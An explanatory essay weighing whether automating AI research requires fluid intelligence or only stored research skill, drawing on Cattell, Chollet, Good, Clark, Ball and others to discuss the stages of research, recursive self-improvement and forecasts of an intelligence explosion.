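# Does automating AI research require fluid intelligence, or is research skill enough?

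## Fluid intelligence, research skill and the feedback loop in AI development

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. The companies that build large language models already use them to write code, run experiments and survey the scientific literature while developing the next generation. A better model may do this work better and so help produce a better successor. Some researchers expect this feedback loop to lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in what AI systems can do. Others think present systems cannot drive such a loop because they have a great deal of stored skill but learn new things inefficiently. Both groups accept that the systems are good at parts of the job, but they disagree about which abilities the whole job requires.

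Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on their results, is tuning a training recipe. The recipe is the list of settings that govern how a new model learns, such as the size of each correction and the number of examples between corrections. The agent's own training data contained thousands of recipes, along with engineers' notes on what went wrong with them. It changes a setting, runs the training, compares the result with the last one and tries again, and after a few hundred rounds it has a faster recipe. Now suppose a researcher notices that a new model gets worse at one kind of task as it grows, which nobody has described before. She has only a few observations and must work out what sort of problem it is before she can apply any of her practised skills.

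The agent is using crystallized research skill, the competence at coding, experiments and literature work that it acquired in training. The researcher needs fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar problems and learn new skills from little experience. Whether AI systems have any fluid intelligence depends a good deal on which of three definitions one uses.

### Three definitions

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who wanted intelligence tests free of cultural bias, introduced the terms fluid and crystallized ability in 1943. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his wording. Cattell described fluid ability as a purely general capacity to perceive relations between any items, "new or old", that grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. He described crystallized ability as long-established habits of judgement in one field, which fluid ability originally built but which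 no longer require insight.

Brown concludes from the two men's letters that Cattell took the idea from the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb, who spoke of intelligence A and intelligence B. Hebb had tested a man whose right temporal lobe had been surgically removed. The man scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests and below average on most of the others. Hebb also observed that a person may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time, but may go on producing it later without that power. This observation bears directly on AI research.

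In people, fluid intelligence and research skill tend to go together. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* sets out Cattell's explanation, the investment theory, which holds that people build crystallized ability over years by applying their fluid ability to learning. An employer can therefore infer something about a job candidate's fluid ability from their great research skill. The inference is much weaker for a language model. Its skills came from text that people wrote and from far more practice than any person could do, so they are poor evidence of how well it would learn something its training didn't cover.

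*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for the knowledge it started with, the amount of practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Skill is only the output of this process. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ puzzle and writes it into a program, the program solves the puzzle, but the intelligence involved is the engineer's.

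Data can give a system skill, just as an engineer's knowledge can. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a simple lookup table. It matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory and returns the stored response. It hardly generalizes, but with enough entries it could play any video game well, because a game can supply unlimited examples.

Chollet also gives "how far the tasks differ from the practice" a mathematical form. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it has b to work from. The generalization difficulty of a task is then

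GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution),

where "solution" is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and "training solution" is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice cases. The ratio runs from 0 (the practice solution already suffices) to 1 (it is no help).

A small example shows how the two programs can give different answers on a new case. Two points on a line are labeled, −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails when a third point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The extra length helps with unexpected cases, but the first two points alone do not justify it.

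A second version of the formula also lets the shortest program use the system's initial state. The recipe-tuning agent's initial state already contains thousands of recipes, so little remains to be worked out and the difficulty is near zero. The difficulty of the researcher's puzzle is presumably much higher. Nobody can calculate either difficulty, because there is no general method for computing H. The formula is useful for identifying what one would have to hold constant before calling an agent's performance intelligent.

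Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence, and he wrote that deep learning might later show stronger generalization than the evidence of 2019 supported. Two later papers question his definition. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)* accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* objects that Chollet's use of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, to put the definition into practice risks defining general intelligence so narrowly that the test measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Both objections seem fair, but neither refutes his narrower point that skill and the ability to acquire it are different quantities.

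Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes on the strategic consequences of AI, proposed a third definition in March 2025 that doesn't refer to practice. He starts from a system's "capacity for thought", meaning the computing power it can use on a problem and the procedure that directs its use. Crystallized intelligence is how well the system performs with very little of that capacity, as when a neural network answers in a single pass. Fluid intelligence is how much it improves on that baseline when it uses its full capacity. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, shows both: one network proposes a move at once, and a search through possible continuations then finds better ones. Chess players similarly play better in a slow game than in a one-minute game. Cotton-Barratt uses the distinction to separate a loop that accumulates knowledge from one that improves the thinking procedure.

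These definitions lead to different conclusions about reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before answering. Suppose such a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems when it answers at once and 80 per cent when it reasons at length. On Cotton-Barratt's definition, the 40-point gain is fluid intelligence, so the model clearly has some. On Chollet's, neither score is informative without knowing how much the model had practised on similar problems. It may have learned to reason at length about this kind of problem from millions of practice problems, in which case the long reasoning is itself a stored skill.

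Chollet's scheme also separates a learning system from the "skill programs" it generates, and counts a finished network with frozen settings as a skill program. A language model in ordinary use fits neither description well. Its settings stay fixed, yet it can learn a pattern from examples within a conversation, though it usually loses the pattern when the conversation ends. So a person who says that AI research needs fluid intelligence may mean that it needs long and careful thought, some of which present models can supply. The person may instead mean that it needs fast learning from few examples, an ability that no amount of reasoning about familiar problems can demonstrate.

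### The stages of AI research and which of them a program can grade

What AI research requires depends on what the work consists of, and there is little evidence about that. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government and universities. It notes that there is no widely accepted picture of the work and, as a start, divides it between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets.

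A finer division, into seven stages, shows that a program can grade the results of only some stages without a person's help. This difference between stages comes up throughout the dispute.

| Stage | Example | Can a program grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Study the training data or the model's memory? | No |
| Forming hypotheses | A guess at why a model fails on long tasks | Only through later experiments |
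| Designing experiments | A comparison that separates two explanations | In part: whether it runs and what it costs |
| Writing code | Implementing a new training method | Largely: tests, speed, memory use |
| Running and debugging | Finding the fault when a run crashes | Largely |
| Interpreting results | Explaining an unexpected drop in accuracy | In part: the statistics, rarely the explanation |
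| Deciding what to do next | Continue, change course or stop | No |

A scored task is one whose result a program can grade automatically, such as training speed or accuracy on a test set. Tuning a training recipe is a scored task from beginning to end, because each attempt gets a number and a higher number is better. In open-ended research, the researcher must choose the hypotheses, the evidence and when to change course. This work often includes scored tasks too. A researcher studying a puzzling model will have them once she has an idea to test, but she must come up with that idea without a score to guide her.

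The boundary does not follow job titles exactly. Toner and colleagues cite a small interview study that sorts the work into six categories. They place "analyzing results" on the engineers' side, though their own list gives "interpreting unexpected results" to the scientists. Checking whether a method beat its rival is routine, but working out why it unexpectedly lost is a different activity, even if the same person does both within an hour.

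Automatic scores matter for a second reason, which goes back to Chollet's hashtable. If a program can grade a task, a developer can have a model attempt it many thousands of times and reinforce whatever scored well. This is reinforcement learning, and it builds skill through practice. We would therefore expect AI systems to become strong at the scored stages first, whether or not they learn efficiently. The workshop's evidence fits this: in mid-2025 engineering, and especially coding, was among the areas where AI systems appeared to add the most value. Current models are also already helping to create the practice that future models learn from. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

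Developers are also automating the scoring of work that used to need a human grader. Toner and colleagues describe the wide use of language models as judges, which filter training data and grade solutions in place of human readers. Such a judge can turn an ungraded task into a graded one, though the grades are only as good as the judge. Developers can check its grade for a bug fix by running the program, but checking its choice of research question may take a year of work on that question, and no one tests the questions it rejects.

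The human share of the research has shrunk somewhat since the workshop. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### The feedback loop

The idea that machines could improve machines is much older than language models. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.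 Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He expected it to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, based on a theory of the brain he adapted from Hebb, whose two kinds of intelligence Cattell had renamed.

Good's definition is stronger than his argument needs. The step from the first machine to the second requires only that the first be better than people at designing machines, not that it also surpass them at law or poetry. If a system could be superb at AI research and mediocre at learning everything else, the feedback loop could begin without an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. But Good does not show that such a system is possible, and the present dispute is largely about whether it is.

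A feedback loop does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before. If the research stays equally hard, a first step of twelve months is followed by steps of six months, three months and so on, and the whole series fits within two years. If each step is also twice as hard as the last, every step takes twelve months and progress does not accelerate. Toner and colleagues' most extreme scenario similarly requires that no persistent bottleneck emerge. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the result does not show how likely they thought it was.

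People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by the phrase. In the broad sense, it is any loop in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next one. AISI uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found the same split among the leading companies, some of which count any feedback from AI into model improvement. In the article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that on a modest reading the process has been under way for years, since engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

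The narrowest of these meanings is also the oldest, and it describes a different mechanism. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had in mind a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. If such a system's working memory were too small for research, it would understand how that memory works, enlarge it directly and carry on as a better researcher within the same session. Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would almost certainly improve very fast.

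Present models cannot do this, because they have no special insight into their own workings. Much like a human researcher, a model that does AI research has to treat its successor, or a copy of itself, as a black box whose behaviour it can measure. It may find that the system's working memory is too small without knowing how to enlarge it. Lermen expects automated research to consist mostly of curating data, tuning parameters and improving practice environments to raise test scores. Much human AI research works the same way. Feedback is slower with this approach, since every improvement requires new experiments and often training a new model, but he still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially.

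Automated research of the kind Lermen describes includes many scored tasks, and a system may get far on these with stored skill. But to rewrite its own algorithm with understanding, a system would need knowledge of neural networks that no person yet has and no training text contains. Lermen thinks true self-rewriting will probably arrive eventually, perhaps after automated researchers discover model designs whose inner workings are easier to understand.

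## The view that AI research needs a general learner

One can accept that present AI systems are useful to researchers and still doubt that they could drive an intelligence explosion. On this view they would first have to become general learners, systems that acquire new skills across domains about as efficiently as a person does. The argument has four steps:

1. Stored skill covers situations that resemble the ones in a system's training data.
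2. At the frontier of research that data runs out, because nobody has yet done the work that would produce it.
3. A system that adapts poorly to unfamiliar situations can therefore refine the current approach to AI but is unlikely to find the next one.
4. Refining one approach brings smaller and smaller gains, so rapid progress cannot last without a new approach.

If refinement could keep producing gains, a system with no talent for finding new approaches might still speed up progress a great deal, so the last step matters as much as the others.

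### Chollet on skill and novelty

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, has defended the early steps of this argument at length. In June 2024, when he was a researcher at Google, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who expect ever larger models to become intelligent are "confusing skill and intelligence" (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*).

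In Chollet's account, a language model is a memory that can fill in the gaps between stored examples. Training fills this memory with small reusable programs. Given a school maths problem, the model finds a program of the right shape, puts in the new numbers and gets the answer. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning. But when no stored program fits, a person builds a new one on the spot from pieces of old ones, and he thought the models of the time could hardly do that. One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. Nine would be no harder than three for a system that had the general method.

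Chollet did not think more training would solve the problem, because the number of possible tasks is infinite and a system that has practised millions of them has still seen practically none. The world also keeps changing. In a perfectly stable environment, evolution could encode the right behaviour in an animal's genes, as he thinks it has for many insects, and the animal would need no intelligence.

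Patel asked Chollet when, during a working day, a programmer at Google would have to do something that no stored template could supply. Chollet replied that programmers deal with novelty all the time, and that an employer who had unknowingly hired a language model would probably find out on the first day. He never named a task that would reveal it. His reply has held up poorly for writing code, at least, since AI companies now routinely give that work to agents.

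According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of his March 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Chollet credits the success of coding agents to verifiable reward signals such as unit tests, and does not think the agents necessarily have more fluid intelligence. A unit test is a short program that checks whether another program does what it should, so coding is well suited to reinforcement learning. The model also learns to predict what code will do when it runs.

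*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest that uses Chollet's puzzles, describes something similar on a smaller scale. Its theme of the year was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and revises the solution. The report concludes that leading models could still reason only about what their knowledge covered. Together, the two accounts suggest, as a rule of thumb, that present methods can automate a task if the model's training covers the subject and something can grade the attempts. In AI research, writing and debugging code meet both conditions, but choosing a question meets only the first.

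### How far Chollet's position has moved

In the 2024 interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80 per cent on his puzzles within a year. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 per cent in a very expensive configuration. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reposted, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Before the result, he had said he would want to know how a model achieved such a score, because a developer could also get one by training on enough similar puzzles.

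In a 2025 talk, Chollet described 2024 as the year when research turned to test-time adaptation, methods that let a system change its own state while it works on a problem. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. By then he mainly criticized models for adapting far less efficiently than people, rather than for being unable to adapt.

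This weakens the third step of the argument. A complete inability to adapt would settle the matter, but an inefficient learner may get there with more practice, so the question is how much time and computing power that takes. In AI research, more practice is easy to provide when an experiment takes ten minutes on one chip, but prohibitively expensive when each attempt takes a month on thousands of chips, as a test of a new way to train very large models might.

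For the fourth step, Chollet relies mainly on his reading of the field's history. He told Patel that AI progressed faster around 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousandth of the people, because those people were exploring more directions. He said language models had since "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and everyone was working on variations of the same thing. He gave no measurements of the rate of progress in either period. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he makes a narrower claim, that large-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has "plateaued on true generalization". If he is right, a million automated researchers might simply add more effort to the direction that is already crowded, because they are trained on the recent literature.

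Chollet was talking about human researchers there, and about programmers in his exchange with Patel on jobs, so applying his view to automated AI research extends what he said. He does not rule out self-improving AI. His company Ndea is trying to build a different kind of learner, which searches for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data and so should need far fewer examples. Summify reports that he puts the chance of success at around 10 to 15 per cent, expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030, and wants systems that keep improving without people in the loop. He may not expect even those systems to cause an intelligence explosion, since he has argued, in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, that science progresses linearly although it already contains a self-improving component.

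### Whether a new idea is new to the system

The second step of the argument assumes that if nobody in the field has done a task, nothing in the training data resembles it. This doesn't follow because, as Patel pointed out to Chollet, a model is trained on so much data that a task may be unfamiliar to every person and still fall within the range of what the model has learned.

Patel's example was Google's Gemini 1.5. Given a grammar book and a dictionary, it could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers that its training had not covered. Patel took this as evidence that pretraining improves the ability to learn. Chollet thought the model had reused a suitable template from its enormous training data. For AI research, it may not matter much who is right. If templates from other languages are enough for a language the model wasn't trained on, then templates from old training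 methods may be enough for some new ones.

Chollet also agreed with Patel that interpolation "can absolutely be creative", and that people rely on it too. A mathematician proving a theorem does some real search, but she is guided throughout by the shape of proofs she has seen before. Many research ideas are also close to existing ones. For example, someone might take a technique from image recognition, change it slightly and apply it to text. The result is new to the field, although both parts were already in the textbooks.

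Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty helps to show how large this concession is. Suppose a complete description of a new training method takes 10,000 bits, but a system that knows the existing methods needs only 20 more bits to specify how to combine and adjust them. In the version of the formula that counts the system's prior knowledge, the difficulty is 20/10,000, or 0.002, even though the method is new to the field.

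Finding it can still take a very long search. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish about a million candidates. If each candidate takes ten minutes to test, one machine needs twenty years to test them all, and a thousand machines need about a week. At 40 bits, the thousand machines need about twenty thousand years, although the difficulty on the formula has only risen to 0.004. Nobody can search that many candidates blindly, so a researcher, human or artificial, needs some sense of which ones to try.

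Research taste may not depend on fluid intelligence. In the hybrid system that Chollet described to Patel, deep learning supplies intuitions about where to look, and a separate search procedure assembles and tests the programs. He thinks current AI already does the intuition well but lacks the search. An agent that writes programs, runs them and revises them is a crude version of such a search.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Intuitions learned from past successes will favour ideas that resemble those successes. These intuitions should work well for the adaptation from image recognition to text, but they may steer a system away from an approach that looks unpromising by every standard in its training data. If the next major approach is like that, a million rounds of well-guided search could miss it.

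Much of what a laboratory's staff know is absent from any public text, such as which internal dataset has mislabelled entries or why last spring's large training run failed. These facts are as unfamiliar as a new discovery to a model that learned only from public sources. They are just as unfamiliar to a new employee, who picks them up within a few months.

### Whether anyone can describe AI research in advance

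In the same interview, Chollet conceded that a system can show any level of skill at any task without intelligence if someone can "describe the problem and its solution very, very precisely". He also agreed that memorization could automate almost anything, as long as the work did not change.

How far the concession applies to AI research depends on the work. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover an agent tuning a training recipe, because the problem is precise but the solution is unknown. But a program can check whether a new recipe is better, and Chollet's account of coding agents suggests that this is enough. The concession doesn't cover the researcher with the puzzling new model, who cannot yet say precisely what the problem is.

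The condition that the work must not change is also hard to meet, because AI research produces new models that behave in ways earlier ones did not. An engineer who has fixed a thousand crashed training runs will recognise most of next year's crashes, but experience explaining odd behaviours in small models may be less useful for a model ten times larger. Nobody has measured how much of the work stays the same from year to year, and the amount probably differs a great deal between engineering and the study of new models.

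Patel proposed a thought experiment in which a company records the screens of all remote workers and trains a model on the recordings. Chollet accepted that this could automate a great deal. If an AI company did the same with its own researchers, the recordings would show them choosing questions and abandoning projects as well as writing code, so in principle a model could be trained on every stage of research. But some stages provide few examples. A developer can run millions of tests on pieces of code, while a laboratory may make only a few hundred serious choices of direction in a year, and it finds out late or never whether they were right.

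### Learning on the job

A related argument concerns learning on the job. A new member of a research group becomes valuable over months as she learns from her mistakes and the group's habits, but a language model's weights are fixed, so it does not learn this way. Chollet called this "static inference" in 2024 and thought it one of the main limitations of language models. A summary of one Dwarkesh Podcast episode lists continual learning, along with a sleep-like process for distilling experience into lasting memory, among the critical components still missing from agents in real-world work.

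Companies can retrain their models, but even a model retrained every few months would learn from experience more slowly than a person does. Suppose a company releases an updated model every three months, and training and testing take one month. A lesson from everyday use then takes one to four months to reach the released model, or two and a half on average, while a person can use it the same afternoon. The delay matters most in projects where each finding determines the next experiment. A person may go through a hundred such steps between releases, while the model has to get through them with only what it can keep in its notes and working memory.

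Retraining has the large advantage of teaching every copy of the model at once, whereas a laboratory with a thousand human researchers has to teach them more or less one at a time.

The interval between releases could also shrink. The 2024 interview covers Jack Cole's work on Chollet's puzzles. Cole trained a small language model on millions of generated puzzles, then briefly trained a separate fresh copy on each test puzzle. This method scored about 35 per cent. Chollet said such a model got 1 or 2 per cent without the extra training on each puzzle. So learning during the task is technically possible and can make a great difference. But Cole's model was tiny by commercial standards, and the puzzles were small grids of coloured cells. The same procedure would cost far more with a leading model on a month-long research project.

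Faster retraining doesn't help with the shortage of examples. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's settings a little at a time to reduce its errors. Chollet describes this method as using computing power efficiently but wasting a lot of data. A surprising result that turned up once in the laboratory's records provides only one example. Cole could get around this by generating millions of similar puzzles. A research group can do the same once somebody understands the surprising result well enough to write practice problems about it, but by then the hard part is over. Retraining therefore looks like a good substitute for on-the-job learning where the lesson recurs often or someone already understands it, and a poor one for the first encounter with something new. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises the shortage of data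 as a problem for the whole self-improvement loop.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes these limitations seriously but still thinks the systems are worth using for research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he spoke of a "Decade of Agents", citing the cognitive deficits of current models and the weaknesses of reinforcement learning. He also expected general AI to blend into the economy's long-running growth of about 2 per cent a year. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the company in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses its model, Claude, to speed up pretraining research.

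The two positions are compatible. Fortune (2026) connects the new job with an experiment he ran that March, in which an agent adjusted a small model's training code for two days without supervision and found 20 improvements. Training time is easy to measure, and according to the general-learner argument, present systems should do well at this kind of refinement.

### Keeping people in the loop

If AI systems lack a general learner's abilities, a laboratory can rely on its staff for them. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, recommend more or less this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They distinguish self-improvement, in which people build a system that then improves itself without them, from co-improvement, in which people and AI systems keep doing AI research together and each makes the other better at it. They think co-improvement would be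 safer and faster.

Their case for speed rests on how past advances came about. They list several pairs of new data and new methods:

| New data | New method |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures | AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images |
| Text gathered from the web | Very large transformers, the networks behind today's language models |
| Examples of people's instructions, with good responses | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
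| Reasoning problems with checkable answers | Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason in steps |

Weston and Foerster write that in each case, human researchers went through many smaller results and dead ends before they succeeded. They believe that the field still lacks some paradigm shifts of this size. They expect a team of people and AI systems to find the missing shifts sooner than AI would alone, because the two are currently good at quite different things.

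The list supports the second step of the general-learner argument better than anything in Chollet's interview. Each advance came with data that somebody had to collect or create for it, so a system trained on what existed beforehand would have had little to learn from. But Weston and Foerster also note that leading developers now routinely have models create training data and judge answers. In late 2025, they thought systems that rewrite their own code and design were still at a very early stage.

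They want developers to train AI systems for research collaboration as deliberately as they have trained them for coding. That would require new benchmarks and training data for every stage of research, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analyzing errors. Their aim is better research, which they contrast with projects that automate the whole process and produce papers faster.

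This position paper reports no experiment that compares mixed teams with autonomous systems. Weston and Foerster also present their claim about speed as temporary. They expect AI to surpass people at every measurable task in the long run, and they say successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligent system able to improve itself. So they claim only that current machines can't yet do everything a human researcher does.

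Their programme might shorten that period. They observe that AI skills tend to improve once developers target them, as happened with coding. If the right training can make a system good at choosing problems with a colleague, it will probably also make the system better at choosing them alone, which would weaken the case for the colleague. Someone who thinks choosing problems needs fluid intelligence would expect the gains from such training to stall at some point.

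People also can't keep up with an agent that finishes an experiment every ten minutes, because it runs 144 a day, more than a researcher can read carefully. Co-improvement can be the faster route only if people leave most results unread and spend their time on the few decisions where their judgement is still better than the system's.

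## The view that engineering skill and persistence are enough

A system that is unlikely to find the next approach to AI might still get a long way by refining the current one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues this in *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay from his newsletter. He accepts much of what Chollet says about invention, writing that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but he thinks it may not need to in order to automate its own development.

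### General relativity or Lego

Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity, which required Einstein to replace the accepted picture of gravity, or more like building a large Lego model, which anyone patient enough can do one brick at a time. If it is like Lego, a competent and persistent system could do most of it, but if it is like Einstein's work, automating it has to wait for systems with rare insight.

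Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego. Researchers take a system that works well, scale up something that goes into it, such as data or computing power, fix what breaks, and scale up again. Suppose a team doubles the number of chips in a training run, and the run now stalls several times a day because some chip is always failing. An engineer makes the run save its progress more often and restart by itself, and the team can then double the chips again without needing a new idea about intelligence. Clark accepts that ideas such as the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each input, can transform the field, but he considers them rare. Chollet, by contrast, thinks the field moved faster when its researchers explored more directions.

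Clark says much of the remaining work consists of running existing experiments with different settings. Intuition helps researchers pick which settings to vary, but he thinks AI can take over that choice too. He cites neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, as an early version of this.

Clark's evidence that AI can do engineering work is that scores on public benchmarks of coding, reproducing papers and tuning models have risen steeply since 2023. He also notes that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and agents can now work alone on tasks of that length. One agent can also direct several others on a large project. Clark concludes that AI can automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering". He is unsure how much of AI research it can automate, since some of that work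 may require different skills, but he thinks it "safe to bet" that relatively uncreative systems can push themselves forward, though more slowly than inventive ones would.

### From engineering to a successor built without people

Clark goes further, putting the chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, and at 30 per cent for 2027. He expects a demonstration on a smaller model sooner, within a year or two, because the leading models cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard. Clark says he reached this view reluctantly and mainly from public information. His company sells AI systems, and Lermen (2026), in a preprint that cites the forecast, advises reading commercial laboratories' public statements in context.

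The Lego argument does not support the forecast on its own, because an AI that does research without people must also do the part that isn't like building with Lego. Clark prefers 2028 to 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some "creativity and heterodox insights", which AI systems have not yet shown in a major way. His 60 per cent estimate therefore also depends on the premise that models will become creative enough to replace human researchers if the scaling trends continue.

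Clark acknowledges that the evidence for that premise is preliminary. In one project, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting to a wider circle of mathematicians. Clark notes that mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI. He also mentions Move 37, the surprising move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. In ten years, nothing more impressive has replaced it as the standard example of machine insight, which he counts as a weak sign against his view.

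He also says that if fully automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current paradigm has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something to get past it. Chollet already believes something close to this. They seem to disagree more about whether present methods will supply inventiveness than about whether AI research ultimately needs it.

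The forecast can also be read as a weaker claim. At one point Clark describes the milestone as a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". A model could do this by carrying out its laboratory's existing recipe from start to finish. This would save a great deal of labour, but repeating the recipe on the same data and chips would not give a better model the second time. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly separates bounded self-refinement, which converges on a result that developers can evaluate and is already industrial practice, from open-ended recursive self-improvement.

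Clark has since become somewhat more cautious. In *Import AI 467*, published later in 2026, he discusses a study in which agents did the engineering for two unpublished research projects but failed to produce original research, and he comments that "the singularity could be delayed". He also reports there that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. He thinks this could reflect either creative intuition or great skill at problems that people had already chosen.

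### A faster car or a flying one

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a related argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026). He describes AI research and engineering as work such as optimizing complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces people use to work with a model. He considers much of it "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". In support, he cites laboratory executives, who have said for years that the line between research and engineering is false. OpenAI gives both researchers and engineers the title "Member of the Technical Staff".

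Ball asks readers to assume this description so that he can discuss its consequences, and he thinks the debate about whether automation will happen is largely over. But the description leaves out the step of coming up with an idea to test.

Ball acknowledges that models are unreliable at carrying out experiments over several days and "often fall down altogether" at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas. But he asks whether they need to do this, since a brilliant researcher could supply the idea and have a large number of automated junior researchers test countless versions of it. Today she might spend months persuading colleagues and managers to try it once. People would still have to decide which projects get computing time, and Ball thinks this bureaucratic bargaining is much harder to automate than coding.

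Ball distinguishes two outcomes: faster progress within the current paradigm, and a change in the nature of AI. He compares the first to a bystander seeing one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and then another at 300. The faster car is close to a world record, but to the bystander both are just extremely fast. He compares the second outcome to a car that has taught itself to fly. Ball says nobody knows which to expect. The Lego argument supports only the first outcome, because a system's skill at adding bricks is no reason to think it can change the nature of AI.

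### Why slow learning may cost little

By Chollet's definition, a system that needs an enormous amount of practice to acquire a skill is not very intelligent. To a company that wants the work done, the amount of practice matters only as an expense. The company pays for a language model's practice once, and every copy of the model then has the skill.

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to become good at diagnosing crashed training runs, and a model needs a million hours of simulated practice to reach the same level. The model learns a thousand times less efficiently, but its skill can be copied. Training 10,000 people would take ten million hours of practice, while 10,000 copies of the model would need only the original million. The model therefore requires less total practice whenever a laboratory needs more than 1,000 workers. It can also learn in less calendar time. A person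 cannot practise in parallel, but a developer can run 10,000 simulations at once and finish the million hours in about four days.

The copies then work without rest. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, about as many as four people on 40-hour weeks. Ball expects the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with agents making up nearly all of it. Persistence can also make up for a low success rate. If one attempt in fifty produces a useful change and a program can identify it, the other forty-nine use only computing time.

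But a chip that is running an agent is not available for experiments. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten thousand of them are likely to suggest many of the same things, whereas ten thousand people would bring different educations and hunches to a problem. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that models will become central to AI development without causing a fast takeoff, because adding more computing power and more agents brings more loss and repetition.

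Copying also helps only with skills that the laboratory will use many times. A million hours of practice is worthwhile for handling crashes that happen every day, but not for handling an unusual problem that occurs once. Whether inefficient learning matters therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of recurring problems.

### Many tools and no single mind

Automating AI research may not depend on the abilities of any one AI system. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, describes a process in which many specialised tools each make research somewhat easier and so help people build better tools. It rejects the picture of a single entity that modifies itself until it is superintelligent.

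The essay's leading example is Theano, a software library that predates language models. Training a neural network requires gradients, which measure how each setting affects the network's error. Researchers once derived these by hand for each type of model, which was slow and prone to mistakes. Theano automated the mathematics, so many more people could build and train networks. It had no fluid intelligence, yet the essay credits this kind of automation, together with large datasets and graphics chips, with bringing about the deep learning revolution.

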